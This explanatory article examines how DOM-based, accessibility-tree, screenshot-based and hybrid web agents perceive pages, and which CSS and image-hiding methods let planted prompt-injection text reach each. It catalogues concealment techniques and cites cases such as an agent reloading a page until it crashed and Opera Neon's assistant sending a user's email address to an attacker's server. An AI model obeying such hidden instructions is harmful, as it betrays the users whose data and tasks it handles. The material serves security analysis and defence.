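# Screenshot-based and DOM-based web agents, and which hidden text reaches each

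## How a web page becomes a picture for people and text for machines

A web agent is a system in which a language model reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating to carry out a user's task, such as booking a hotel or filling in a form. At each step, the agent program gives the model the task and an observation of the current page, which may be a screenshot, text taken from the page's code, or both. The code can contain text that never appears on the screen, and the screen can show words that aren't in the code, so two agents may read different text on the same page.

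The difference matters for security because some people put instructions for agents in web pages and hide them from human visitors. Whether a hiding method works against a given agent depends largely on how a browser turns code into a picture.

### Planted instructions, and why people hide them

Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a developer has given to a language model. In the direct form, the attacker types that text into the chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tried it on Bing Chat, which Microsoft had built into a sidebar of its Edge browser. With the user's permission, the sidebar could read the open page, and instructions on that page affected the model even when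 the user could not see them.

These programs are vulnerable because the developer's instructions and the text of a stranger's web page reach the model in a single stretch of natural language. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications cannot reliably keep the two separate. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which a visitor's input ran as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against expecting the same fix here, since current models only predict the next token and do not inherently distinguish data from instructions.

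An attacker does not have to hide the instruction. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can post only visible content, such as comments, reviews or adverts, and words the instruction as a helpful note about the user's task. But a user who glances at the agent's window may notice visible text, and a moderator may remove it. McHugh calls the innocent-looking document around an instruction its carrier, and treats concealment as a separate component. If the instruction is in white text on a white résumé, the résumé is the carrier and the white type is the concealment. With concealment, the attacker does not have to make the instruction itself sound innocent to human readers. Concealment does not weaken the attack as long as the text still reaches the model. The definition in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of the security foundation OWASP's list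 of risks in language-model software, therefore covers text that people cannot perceive, provided that the model parses it.

Planted instructions already exist on the open web, though they are rare. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 known phrases, and checked the matches. They found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. The search could find only phrases on its list, so the true number is higher. Two further sources brought their collection to 15,387 instructions. About 70% of these were in places browsers never display, such as code comments, metadata and HTTP headers (the lines a server sends ahead of the page itself). Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, 236 of the instructions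 were visible and 2,703 were hidden by styling; nearly all the rest were gone.

The most common purpose of these texts was to make the model produce rubbish. About 4,100 were meant to make AI systems leave personal or copyrighted material alone, about 3,100 to unmask bots, and only thirteen to obtain secrets or the system's own instructions. A site owner with any of these aims has reason to hide the text so that the page looks normal to human customers.

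### From code to pixels

A page arrives as HTML, a long string of text in which tags mark the headings, paragraphs and buttons. The browser parses this string into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree of all the elements and text in the page. This step doesn't depend on what the page will look like. Mariko Kosaka of Google's Chrome team explains in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* that the parser never rejects a page, but repairs faulty markup instead. Scripts can then change the tree, so the DOM may contain text that was not in the HTML the server sent.

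Next the browser reads the page's CSS, the rules that govern appearance, and works out a computed style for every node in the DOM, including its font size, its colour and whether to display it. Nodes have computed styles even on a page without any CSS, because the browser has a default style sheet.

Layout is the third step. The browser walks through the DOM and the computed styles and builds a layout tree, which records the position and size of each box. Text first drops out at this step, because an element with display:none is left out of the layout tree, although it remains in the DOM. An element with visibility:hidden still gets a box and takes up space on the page. CSS can also insert words before or after an element, and Kosaka notes that these words are in the layout tree but not in the DOM.

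Once layout has set where everything goes, the browser turns the layout tree into an ordered list of drawing steps in the paint stage, for instance the background, then the text, then a rectangle. Later steps cover earlier ones where they overlap, and a property called z-index can change the order. A sentence covered by a rectangle is therefore complete in the DOM, the layout tree and the list of drawing steps, but it doesn't appear in the final picture.

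In the last steps, which produce the picture, the browser divides the page into layers, cuts these into tiles, turns the tiles into pixels (rasterising) and combines them into a frame (compositing). Harrelson's *RenderingNG architecture*, which describes Chrome's current rendering system, lists twelve stages in all and treats opacity, clipping and scrolling as operations on a finished bitmap. Text with an opacity of zero can therefore go through style and layout like any other text and disappear only when the browser applies the opacity. To scroll, the browser moves layers it has already rasterised and composes a new frame from the part that now falls within the viewport, the portion of the page visible in the window.

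### Where the accessibility tree branches off

Blind visitors, who can't see the rendered image, can use a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud. The screen reader needs to know, for example, that an element is a button named "Add to basket". For this the browser builds a second structure, the accessibility tree. *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2*, a draft from the web standards body W3C, describes it as a parallel tree of objects with roles, states and properties. The tree has also proved convenient for language models.

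The accessibility tree branches off from the rendering process after layout. According to *How Chrome Accessibility Works*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the DOM and CSS produce the layout tree, and the DOM and layout tree then produce the accessibility tree. Chromium's *Blink Accessibility* adds that the browser updates the accessibility tree once layout has settled, in parallel with the graphics processor's work. Other engines need not work the same way, but Servo's *Generating accessibility trees for web content* describes a similar order in an independent engine, which updates the tree as part of recalculating layout. Both engines use the page's styles and geometry to build the tree, without using the finished pixels.

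The accessibility tree, which screen readers use, matches neither the DOM nor the picture. Chromium's list of common reasons for withholding an element from screen readers includes display:none, visibility:hidden and the aria-hidden attribute, which a page author can use to remove something that sighted visitors still see. The list does not include faint colour or an overlapping box. The tree can also contain text that sighted visitors never see, such as the heading positioned far above the top of the page in W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*.

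### Reaching and obeying

Planted text reaches an agent if it is present and legible in the agent's observation. Whether the agent then obeys it is a separate question. Shapira and colleagues divide an attack into four stages: injection, perception, interpretation and execution. Text reaches the agent at the perception stage, which depends on the browser and the agent program. Whether the agent obeys is decided during interpretation and execution, and depends mostly on the model, its training and any safeguards around it.

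The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of trials in which the agent does what the planted text asks. If an agent can obey only what reaches it, that rate is a product:

attack success rate = share of trials in which the text reaches the agent × share of those trials in which the agent obeys

An attack success rate of 5% may mean that the hidden text always reaches the model and the model follows it one time in twenty, or that the text reaches the model one time in twenty and the model follows it every time. Both agents look equally safe, but the second agent's rate could rise to 100% if someone changed what it is given to read.

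Published figures do not always distinguish instructions that never reached a model from those it received but did not follow. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found, gave 13 models the surrounding pages in four forms, and asked for a summary. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, against 0.2% on the raw server response with its headers. The researchers attribute the difference to markup and headers, which show the model that the text was in an odd place. This is plausible, but converting a page to plain text also removes headers and comments, and headers held about half of all the instructions in the collection. Any of the 100 that came from a header could not have reached a model in the plain-text runs, but would still have counted as not followed. If the sample had many of these, models follow the instructions they receive in plain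 text more often than 3.9% suggests.

### One page, ten hiding places

An invented page makes it easier to examine the first question, whether a piece of text reaches the agent. A shop sells a desk lamp on a white product page with a photograph, a price, a basket button, a description and some reviews. Somewhere in the page is the sentence "The code word is teapot". Because the sentence gives no orders, a tester can ask an agent to open the page and report the code word without also testing whether the agent obeys hidden instructions. A right answer shows that the text reached the agent, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model can overlook a sentence it was given.

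Now suppose ten versions of the page, each with the sentence in a different hiding place.

| Hiding method | What the browser does with the sentence | What a sighted visitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| display:none | Keeps it in the DOM and gives it no box | Nothing, and no gap |
| visibility:hidden | Reserves space for it and paints no letters | A blank gap in the description |
| opacity:0 | Lays it out and renders it fully transparent | The same blank gap |
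| Far off-screen | Places it beyond the top or left edge, where scrolling does not go | Nothing, and no gap |
| Below the first screen | Lays it out and paints it normally, further down | Nothing at first; ordinary text after scrolling |
| Under a banner | Paints it, then paints a cookie notice over it | The notice, and the sentence after closing it |
| Pale grey on white | Paints it in nearly the colour of the background | Apparently empty space; faint letters on a close look |
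| 4-pixel type | Paints it at a quarter of the usual text size | A thin line of specks; legible after zooming in |
| Only in an aria-label | Stores it as the basket button's name for screen readers | The button, looking as it always does |
| Only inside an image | Paints a photograph whose pixels form the letters | The words, in small print on the lamp's box |

The image is the odd case because the sentence is absent from the page's text but visible to anyone who looks closely at the photograph. An attacker who used it would be counting on shoppers to ignore the small print on a box.

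Whether text below the first screen is hidden depends on the definition. W3C considers content visible if it affects pixels in the viewport or in any part of the document that can be scrolled into it, so the sentence further down the page is visible and the one beyond the top edge is not. Khodayari and colleagues count text outside the viewport as hidden. They also count text whose contrast ratio, a measure of the difference in brightness between text and background, is below 4.5:1, though many people can still read such text without trouble. Their rule for tiny type is narrower. It covers only letters of one pixel or less, so it doesn't cover the 4-pixel sentence. On balance, their count of 2,703 instructions hidden by styling is probably somewhat too high.

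It remains the best available guide to which methods people use. Low contrast was the most frequent, with 2,397 cases, followed by covering the text with another element (1,860), placing it outside the viewport (1,802) and using very small type (1,358). The two most obvious styles for hiding text, display:none and visibility:hidden, together accounted for 281 cases, and zero opacity for 20. The counts average more than three per hidden instruction because people often combine methods, most commonly small type, a faint colour and an overlapping element.

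Hiding text with a style requires control over the page's markup, which the shop has, and which an advertiser has inside its own frame. A customer who can only type plain text into a review form cannot make it transparent or move it off the screen, though the review may well appear below the first screen, and some shops accept photographs. This may partly explain why, in the Common Crawl pages, site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions and commenters only 1.8%.

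## What each kind of web agent is given to read

An agent's developer decides which of the browser's structures to copy for the model and how to reduce the copy to a size the model can take. Whether hidden text reaches the model is mostly a side effect of those decisions.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of browsing agents, describes two ways for a model to name the target of its next click or keystroke. If the model reads text, the program attaches an identifier to every element, and the model replies with the identifier of the one it wants. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the reply might be to click element 1582. If the model reads an image, it gives the coordinates of a point on the screen. Coordinates require only a picture, but to assign identifiers a program has to go through the page's code, and it usually passes on some of the text it finds there.

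For the basket button on the lamp shop's page, the four designs come out roughly like this:

| Design | What the model receives for the button | How the model asks for a click |
|---|---|---|
| DOM-based | A line in a list of elements: number 35, button, "Add to basket" | "Click element 35" |
| Accessibility-tree | A line in an outline of the page: button "Add to basket", reference e12 | "Click e12" |
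| Screenshot-based | A picture of the page with the button in it | "Click 850 pixels across, 45 down" |
| Hybrid | The picture, often with a box and the number 35 drawn on the button, and the list as well | "Click element 35", or coordinates |

### DOM-based agents

The simplest text-reading program would send the model the whole DOM. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) says this can work for simple pages but is impractical for real web applications, mainly because of their size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who built a DOM filter called Prune4Web, report that the DOMs of real pages contain 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) took tasks on live websites from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark and found that 42% of the raw DOM snapshots were too long for GPT-4o, which can read 128,000 tokens at once.

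DOM-based agents therefore depend on filters. Schiepanski and Piël's filter, D2Snap, is designed to preserve the elements an agent can act on and the features that distinguish them. With it, every snapshot fit within the model's limit, using an average of 16.5% of it, or about 21,000 tokens. In Prune4Web, a language model writes a short scoring program for each task, and the program selects the elements that score well. Both filters select elements for their usefulness to the task, and a program may or may not also check whether a sighted visitor could see them.

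Browser Use, an open-source agent library, does apply one. It operates Chromium through the DevTools Protocol, an interface that lets outside programs inspect and control the browser. In an older version of its source code, hosted by the tool directory Glama, the program fetches three things at each step: the DOM, the accessibility tree of every frame, and a layout snapshot with each element's styles, position and place in the painting order. It then merges these into one record per element.

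A function then treats each element as visible unless it has no box in the layout, has display:none or visibility:hidden, has an opacity of zero, or lies entirely outside the viewport. The function does not compare colours or measure letters, and the request for the layout snapshot switches off the options for reporting blended background colours and text opacity. Glama also has what appears to be a later version, with the same checks on display, visibility and opacity. Another setting removes elements that lie behind others. According to Browser Use's *browser settings*, it is on by default and "slightly experimental".

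The model receives the result as an indented list. Glama's copy of the *system prompt*, the instructions that Browser Use gives the model, explains the format. Elements that the model can click or type into appear with a number, their HTML type and their text. Other text, such as a sentence in a product description, has no number, and the model can read it but not click it. An asterisk marks clickable elements that have appeared since the last step. By default the list covers only what is in the viewport, and the model has to scroll to see the rest.

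Besides the list, the same prompt offers the model an extraction action that "gets the full loaded page content", including parts not currently in view. The agent's user can assign the extraction to a different model, and Browser Use's *All Parameters* suggests a small, fast one, since it only has to pull text from the page. A sentence far down the lamp page may therefore never appear in the list and still enter the agent's notes through the smaller model. Tests that cover only the step-by-step list will miss this route.

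The list also omits some visible text. The older version does not read frames from other websites; its developers had marked the option to do so as experimental. Many adverts run in such frames, so their words could appear on the screen and in a screenshot but not in the list.

### Accessibility-tree agents

An accessibility-tree agent relies on the browser for most of the choice of what the model reads, because the browser has already reduced the page to roles, names and states for screen readers. Playwright, Microsoft's library for automating browsers, gives language models this reduced page through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Chrome DevTools has a similar MCP server. The agent requests a snapshot and gets an outline, in which one line might list a text box with the name "Display name" and the reference e12. To type into the box,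 the model calls a tool with that reference.

The accessibility tree leaves out most of a page's markup. *Building Browser Agents* gives the example of a form field whose code is mostly machine-generated class names and whose visible label the page's author has hidden from screen readers. The tree reduces this to a text box with a name, which is shorter and clearer for an agent. However, the model then reads the name the page's author gave the element, which may not match any words on the screen.

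The quality of the accessibility tree depends on the site's accessibility work. Many live sites fall short of the W3C's accessibility guidelines, which *Building Browser Agents* attributes to developers not investing the extra effort. Playwright's *Vision Mode* describes a typical gap, a gear icon without an accessible name. The icon is missing from the snapshot, so the agent switches to a screenshot for one step, finds the gear about 850 pixels across and 45 down, and clicks there. The settings panel that opens has proper names, so the agent goes back to using element references. Playwright also recommends working from screenshots for canvas apps, where a script draws directly into an area of pixels and leaves no elements to list.

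Another weakness of the tree is that it tends to list a dialog and the page behind it side by side, without showing which is in front. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada et al., 2026) shows a model failing on a flight-booking page because it kept trying to use the form behind a privacy notice. The paper also lists, as one of the format's known defects, that visually hidden elements remain in the tree.

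Their own program cleans up the tree before the model reads it. It separates dialogs from the background, merges duplicates, groups elements by region and shortens long paragraphs. If a long paragraph contains a keyword from the user's task, the program keeps the words around the keyword. Otherwise it keeps only the first characters. This shortens the text considerably, but it also means that a planted sentence next to a keyword is more likely to reach the model than one in the middle of an unrelated paragraph.

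### Screenshot-based agents

*SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, defines screenshot-based agents strictly. The model receives the system prompt, the user's instruction, the current screenshot, and a history of earlier screenshots and actions, but no HTML or DOM. Because of this history, a sentence that was on the screen at step three can still be in the model's input at step ten, after the agent has left that page.

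The best-known screenshot-based agents are the computer-use tools of the large AI companies. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how websites can tell agents apart, reports that the tools for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini show the model screenshots and carry out its mouse and keyboard actions, in a browser or on a whole desktop. OpenAI's Operator, which used a model that combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning, worked the same way. Kang and colleagues also count Skyvern, an open-source agent, as vision-first, because its makers stress screenshots and computer vision over selectors written against the page's code. "Vision-first" is a weaker claim than *SnapGuard*'s definition, since a vision-first agent may also read page text. The companies' tools don't rule out page text either, because a developer who builds on one can give the model a tool for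 fetching it in the same session.

Kang and colleagues write that screenshot-based agents "approximate" what a human visitor sees. How closely they do so depends on how the program takes the screenshot and what happens to it afterwards.

Most screenshot-based agents capture only the viewport, so the model sees one screenful at a time and has to scroll to find a button further down, which a text-reading agent may already have in its list. Others capture the entire page in one tall image, which includes text below the first screen without any scrolling. Models accept images only up to a certain size, so either the agent program or the company that runs the model has to shrink the image if the page is long.

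Suppose the lamp page is 1,280 pixels wide and 8,000 tall, and the model accepts images of at most 1,600 pixels on the longer side. A full-page capture shrinks to a fifth of its size, so ordinary 16-pixel text ends up about 3 pixels high, too small to read. A capture of the viewport alone, 1,280 by 800, fits without shrinking. An agent that captures whole pages may therefore miss text that a shopper can easily read, unless its program splits the page into several images.

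Shrinking a screenshot also affects clicks. If the program halves the image's width and height, it must double the coordinates in the model's reply, or the click lands in the wrong place. High-density displays cause a similar problem because their screenshots have more pixels than the page has layout units. Browser Use gets the ratio of pixels to layout units from the browser at every step. It also has a cost setting that lets users choose low or high detail for screenshots, and small print that a model can read at high detail may be unreadable at low detail.

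Many programs also add labels to the screenshot before sending it to the model. In this method, called set-of-marks, the program draws a numbered box on each clickable element so that the model can answer with a number instead of estimating coordinates. The program needs positions from the page's code to place the boxes, although the model may never read that code. The boxes and numbers can also cover small text nearby.

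People use the term "screenshot-based" loosely. *MIRAGE* (2026), which attacks the 2024 agent SeeAct with altered images, treats it as representative of screenshot-based agents, but only the first of SeeAct's two stages relies on the screenshot alone. In that stage, a model looks at the screenshot and describes in words what to do next. In the second, another model call turns the description into an action on a particular element, and this call also receives the page's HTML. *MIRAGE* leaves the HTML alone, so it concentrates on the first stage. Text hidden in the HTML enters only at the second stage, too late to change the description, but it could still affect which element the agent clicks.

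### Hybrid agents, and why the labels disagree

A hybrid agent gives the model an image of the page along with text or elements from it. *Probe to Act* (2026) reports that the program usually lays a set of marks over the full page, with a number on each box that matches an entry in the DOM. According to the paper, agents that act on text fail when the target is defined visually or is missing from the parsed code, while agents that act on pixels lose the page's structure. The paper's own agent draws no marks in advance. It matches pixels to DOM elements only when it needs to check a candidate, and it can also find targets that are not in the DOM.

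Web agents commonly read both a screenshot and the DOM or accessibility tree, but studies often classify these hybrids as one type or the other. Kang and colleagues class them by their "primary parsing logic". Their study therefore lists WebSurfer, the browsing agent in Microsoft's AutoGen framework, as an accessibility-tree agent, although it also relies on a set of marks, which only make sense on an image. The label can mislead readers into thinking that instructions inside a photograph can't reach WebSurfer.

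Browser Use is hard to classify. Kang and colleagues call it DOM-based, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists its observation as a textual representation of the DOM. But according to its system prompt, the model may also receive a screenshot with numbered boxes, which the prompt calls the "GROUND TRUTH". Browser Use is a hybrid agent if agents are classified by everything the model receives.

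Both labels can be right, because Browser Use's design depends on its `use_vision` setting. With True, it sends the model a screenshot at every step. With False, it sends none, and the model cannot ask for one. With "auto", the model gets a tool for taking screenshots when it sees a need. Sources disagree on the default. *All Parameters* gives it as "auto", whereas Browser Use's *agent settings* gives it as True. Pydantic, whose software can run Browser Use as a sub-agent, also defaults to True, but describes "auto" as following the vision support declared by the model's maker. Two research groups could therefore each run "Browser Use with default settings" and test different designs, so an attack success rate for Browser Use is hard to interpret without the version and this setting.

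Browsers with a built-in agent are even harder to classify. *What It Is, Not What It Says* contrasts Perplexity's Comet and a browser called Dia, in which the agent is part of the browser, with Browser Use and SeeAct, which control an ordinary browser from outside. Google and Microsoft are adding agents to Chrome and Edge. This distinction is about what carries out the click. A built-in agent has easy access to the DOM, the accessibility tree and screenshots, so being built in does not show which of them its model receives. Shapira and colleagues point out that an extension-based agent such as Do Browser has direct access to the DOM of the pages its user has open. That access does not show what text its model receives either.

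The practical way to find out what a closed product is given to read is to test it, as with the lamp page and its code word. Kang and colleagues built another test, a quiz whose answer buttons have HTML identifiers that do not match their visible words. An agent that chooses by the visible words and one that chooses by the identifiers will press different buttons.

### What each design gains, and what it costs

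A cautious developer would need to consider how well each design works as well as how often hidden text reaches it. Several studies have compared the designs' performance. They use different tasks, models and scoring rules, so their figures can be compared fairly within a row but not between studies.

| Study and tasks | Model | Text or tree only | Screenshot only | Image and text together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
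| Schiepanski and Piël, live websites | GPT-4o | 62% | – | about 68% |
| Takeshita and colleagues, desktop tasks | Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.6%; 20.7% after clean-up | 7.0% | – |
| Contreras and colleagues, desktop tasks with planted instructions | GPT-5.2 | – | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Contreras and colleagues, the same | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 61.5% | 68.0% |

The last two rows come from *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), which used OS-Harm, a benchmark in which an agent meets planted instructions while doing desktop tasks, including web browsing, email and document editing. Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot did not change GPT-5.2's score and raised Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5 points. Screenshots with numbered marks did worse than plain ones for both models, at 56.4%.

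These differences are small for the method. When the researchers divided the tasks into five groups, completion with both inputs had a standard deviation across groups of 4 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Claude. The comparison may also have used only 39 tasks, since 56.4, 59.0 and 61.5% match 22, 23 and 24 successes out of 39. This is only a guess, because 68.0% does not fit that count, but if it is right, the gap between marked and plain screenshots for GPT-5.2 is a single task. Claude's gain from the tree is more likely to be real than GPT-5.2's loss from the marks. The comparison measures only task completion, not how often the agents followed the planted instructions with each kind of input, which a security team would want to know.

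Takeshita and colleagues found a much larger gap in favour of text. They tested Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model small enough to run locally, on 358 tasks from OSWorld, the desktop benchmark on which OS-Harm is built. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in either of two attempts of up to 15 steps. On the 44 tasks in the Chrome browser, the agent solved two with screenshots, eight with the plain accessibility tree and eleven with the cleaned-up tree. On the flight-booking page, the screenshot version recognised the privacy notice correctly and then clicked in the wrong places. Poor aim plausibly explains much of the gap. It would matter less for a stronger model, which may be why GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 do so well on screenshots alone.

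Schiepanski and Piël instead removed the image. Their agent solved 62% of tasks with the accompanying text alone, 5.8 points fewer than with both the text and the marked screenshot. A paired test gave p = 0.37, meaning that a difference this large would often arise by chance. They conclude that the image adds little, but the result is also compatible with a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. A differently worded abstract of *Beyond Pixels* gives 67% for the shortened DOM and 65% for marked screenshots.

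On cost, the sources appear to contradict each other. Playwright's documentation rates snapshots as cheap and screenshots as expensive, while Schiepanski and Piël write that developers have favoured screenshots because they use so few tokens. Which is cheaper depends on how much text the page contains. An older guide to Browser Use, Glama's copy of the *agent settings*, puts a screenshot at roughly 800 to 1,000 tokens with GPT-4o, or about a fifth of a cent, depending on screen size. That figure stays about the same however long the page is, but the token count for text grows with the page: a short form may need a few hundred tokens as an accessibility snapshot, the cleaned-up trees of Takeshita and colleagues stayed at or below about 3,500, and a D2Snap snapshot averages some 21,000. A screenshot can therefore cost more than the text of a short form but much less than that of a long page.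 Playwright's ratings also come from the makers of a snapshot tool.

Cost gives developers a reason to filter text heavily, and some of that filtering happens to remove hidden text. But they also have a reason to add another channel whenever the current one isn't enough to complete a task, as Playwright's users do for the unnamed gear icon.

### A hybrid agent receives what either channel carries

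An agent that reads two descriptions of a page can pick up planted text from either. If T is the set of hiding places from which text reaches the model through the page's code, and I the set from which it reaches the model through the image, a hybrid agent is exposed to the union of the two:

exposure of a hybrid agent = T ∪ I

A hybrid agent reads both the accessibility tree and screenshots, and each generally contains text the other lacks. It therefore gets more text than an agent that reads only one of them. On the lamp page, for example, a sentence in the basket button's aria-label appears only in the tree, and a sentence printed on the box in the photograph appears only in the screenshot.

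Shapira and colleagues make the same point when they write that hybrid methods "broaden the attack surface". In one of their demonstrations, they tested OpenOperator, which combines screenshots with DOM parsing. They posted an image on their test website with text telling the agent to keep reloading the page, and OpenOperator did so for several minutes until it crashed. The DOM alone would have shown that there was an image, but not the words in it.

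A hybrid agent can read at most what a screenshot agent and a DOM agent would read together, and it may read somewhat less. The program may shorten the text list because it also sends a picture, or its marks may cover part of the picture. The text list may also have a length limit. In the older copy of Browser Use on Glama, the default limit is 40,000, presumably in characters, so text late in a very long list may never reach the model.

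An agent with optional channels is exposed through every channel it uses during a task, even those it uses rarely. Browser Use on "auto" may run for ten steps on text alone and then take one screenshot. A Playwright agent may read snapshots for most of a task and fetch an image only for one missing icon. For these agents, the union of channels has to cover the whole session, including extraction tools and any separate model call such as SeeAct's second stage. Testing one page at one step will usually understate their exposure.

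The formula covers what reaches the model, but a hybrid agent might in principle be harder to persuade. If an instruction appears in the element list but not in the screenshot, the model has a reason to distrust it that a text-only agent lacks. The Browser Use prompt seems to invite this comparison by calling the screenshot the ground truth, but it tells the model to use the screenshot to judge its progress and make sure it clicks the right elements. It does not tell the model to disregard text missing from the screenshot. The agent program could make the comparison before the model reads anything, which is the idea behind several detection methods.

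A second channel is worth adding only if it improves the agent enough to justify the extra exposure to hidden text. Contreras and colleagues report that adding the accessibility tree to screenshots raised task completion by 6.5 points with Claude Opus 4.5, a gain for which a developer may well accept that exposure. With GPT-5.2, the tree brought no measurable improvement over screenshots alone, and it would still have carried hidden text.

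## Text that is not painted, lies outside the screenshot or is covered

Six of the ten hiding places on the lamp shop's page keep the code-word sentence out of a screenshot of the first screen, but all six leave it in the page's code. An agent that reads the code may still miss the sentence, depending on whether its program takes the raw HTML, the text that the browser reports as rendered, or the accessibility tree. The table shows what usually happens in each case, and also covers zero-size and clipped text, which people use to hide text too.

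| Hiding method | Raw HTML | Rendered text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| display:none | Yes | No | No | No |
| visibility:hidden | Yes | No | No | No |
| opacity:0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zero size or clipped | Yes | Yes, in most browsers | Usually | No |
| Far off-screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Below the first screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | After scrolling, or in a full-page capture |
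| Under a banner | Yes | Yes | Usually | Once the banner is gone |

Hidden text can reach a hybrid agent if either of its columns contains a "Yes". A DOM-based agent with its own filter, such as Browser Use, may drop more text than the table shows.

### Text with no box, or a box with no letters

A program that downloads a page and strips the tags without running a browser doesn't compute styles. It may discard scripts and comments, but it keeps a sentence that a separate style sheet hides with display:none. If the program instead sends the model the raw HTML, the style may be included, but the model would have to connect it with the sentence.

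If the program does run a browser, its developer can choose between two properties for reading an element's text. textContent returns all the text inside the element, even the code of scripts, while innerText returns roughly what a visitor would see. According to MDN's *HTMLElement*, a reference page for web developers, people easily confuse the two, but only innerText takes account of how the text is rendered.

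WHATWG's *Semantics, structure, and APIs of HTML documents*, part of the HTML Standard, defines how innerText works. The browser goes through an element's contents in order, leaving out text with no layout box and text whose computed visibility is anything but "visible". The first condition removes the sentence under display:none, and the second removes it under visibility:hidden. One of the *getter tests* in the source code of Cobalt, a small Google browser, puts three letters in a visibility:hidden container and checks that innerText returns an empty string.

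innerText usually omits display:none text, but if a program asks for the innerText of an element that is itself not rendered, the browser returns all the text inside it. WHATWG notes that this "can produce surprising results". For example, an agent program that reads the innerText of the whole lamp page doesn't get the display:none sentence, because the page is rendered. A program that reads the innerText of each paragraph separately does get it, because the hidden paragraph has no box and the browser treats it as not rendered. A visibility:hidden paragraph still has a box, so neither program gets its text.

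An element counts as rendered if it has a layout box, though Firefox used a different definition until version 63, as emilio reported in *InnerText doesn't use the spec definition for "being rendered"*. For this purpose, the standard gives the options in a drop-down list boxes even while the list is closed. If the shop added the sentence as an option in the lamp's colour menu, the sentence would be in the page's innerText, but a screenshot of the closed menu would show only the selected colour.

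The accessibility tree normally omits text with either style. Both are on Chromium's list of reasons to leave an element out of the tree, and W3C's WAI-ARIA specification, which defines the tree's roles and states, has the same rule. However, a visible button can take its accessible name from another element through an attribute called aria-labelledby, and the browser uses that element's text even if it is hidden. If the basket button were labelled with the sentence this way, an accessibility-tree agent would receive the sentence as the button's name.

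Neither style has to be permanent. Shops often use them for closed menus and tabs, and a click or mouse movement can bring the text into view. Kang and colleagues built a page with a button that appeared only while the mouse was over a panel, and ran six agents on it 30 times each. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button. Both take elements from the page's code or accessibility tree, which may be how they found it, but Skyvern also extracts a list of elements and never clicked it. The evidence is indirect because the researchers logged the agents' actions on the page, not what their models received.

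### Transparent, zero-size and clipped text

The steps for innerText don't check opacity, size or position. A transparent sentence has a layout box and a computed visibility of "visible", so the browser returns it. SuikaWiki's *rendered*, a set of Japanese notes on the HTML Standard, lists opacity:0 as a case in which an element still counts as rendered. The same applies to letters of zero size and text cut off by a tiny container. Browsers have differed on clipped text, though. zalan (2022), in *HTMLElement.innerText should return the content of a clipped box*, reported that WebKit, the engine in Safari, handled it incorrectly, so the same extraction program may have produced different text in Safari and Chrome.

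The accessibility tree usually keeps such text for a good reason. Many web developers put instructions for blind visitors in a box one pixel wide, where screen readers can read them but sighted visitors don't see them. Automation tools also accept transparent elements. Before clicking an element, Playwright checks that it has a size and is not under visibility:hidden, but it counts an element with zero opacity as visible.

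Filters that check opacity can still miss transparent text because opacity isn't inherited. If a container has an opacity of zero, everything in it is transparent, but the computed opacity of each paragraph inside is still 1. A filter therefore has to check every element above the paragraph as well as the paragraph itself. This is unnecessary with visibility:hidden, since the paragraph inherits the value unless the page's author overrides it.

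#### Text-reading plugins in 2024

*WIPI* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of ways to hide text. It covered ChatGPT with web plugins, custom versions of ChatGPT with web access, and three open models with a browsing extension. These systems mostly fetched a page's text and answered questions about it. OpenAI has since withdrawn the plugins, so the results are dated, but the same mechanism applies to any agent that reads page text without checking styles.

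The researchers used one plugin, Web Pilot, for the comparison. They copied four real pages (a news site, a forum, a blog and a search page), planted ten instructions in them and ran each combination five times, for 200 runs per hiding method.

| Hiding method | Runs in which the agent obeyed |
|---|---|
| Letters of almost zero size | 93% |
| Text in the background colour | 96% |
| Zero opacity | 97% |
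| Position far above the page | 94.5% |

The best and worst methods differ by eight runs in 200, too few to rank them. Each success rate is also a minimum for how often the hidden text reached the model, so the transparent text got through in at least 97% of runs. Success also depended on wording. When the researchers planted the same instructions in Web Pilot's pages without the surrounding phrases they had developed to make the model comply, the success rate fell from 97% to 35.5%.

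#### Opera Neon

In 2025, Opera Neon, a browser with a built-in agent, passed transparent text to its model. *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, a competing browser maker, describes a test page with instructions in an element of zero opacity. When a user asked the assistant to summarise the page, the browser extracted the whole HTML structure, including the transparent element. The assistant then opened the user's Opera account page, read the email address there and sent it to the researchers' server.

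Opera confirmed the attack but could reproduce it in only 10% of attempts, which it attributed to the randomness of language models. It does not say how many attempts it made. If the browser sent the whole HTML every time, the hidden text always reached the model, and the low rate was due entirely to how the model responded to it. Opera also rated the attack as complex because a user had to visit the malicious page and then give the right command. But the command in the demonstration was a request for a summary, one of the most common requests to such an assistant.

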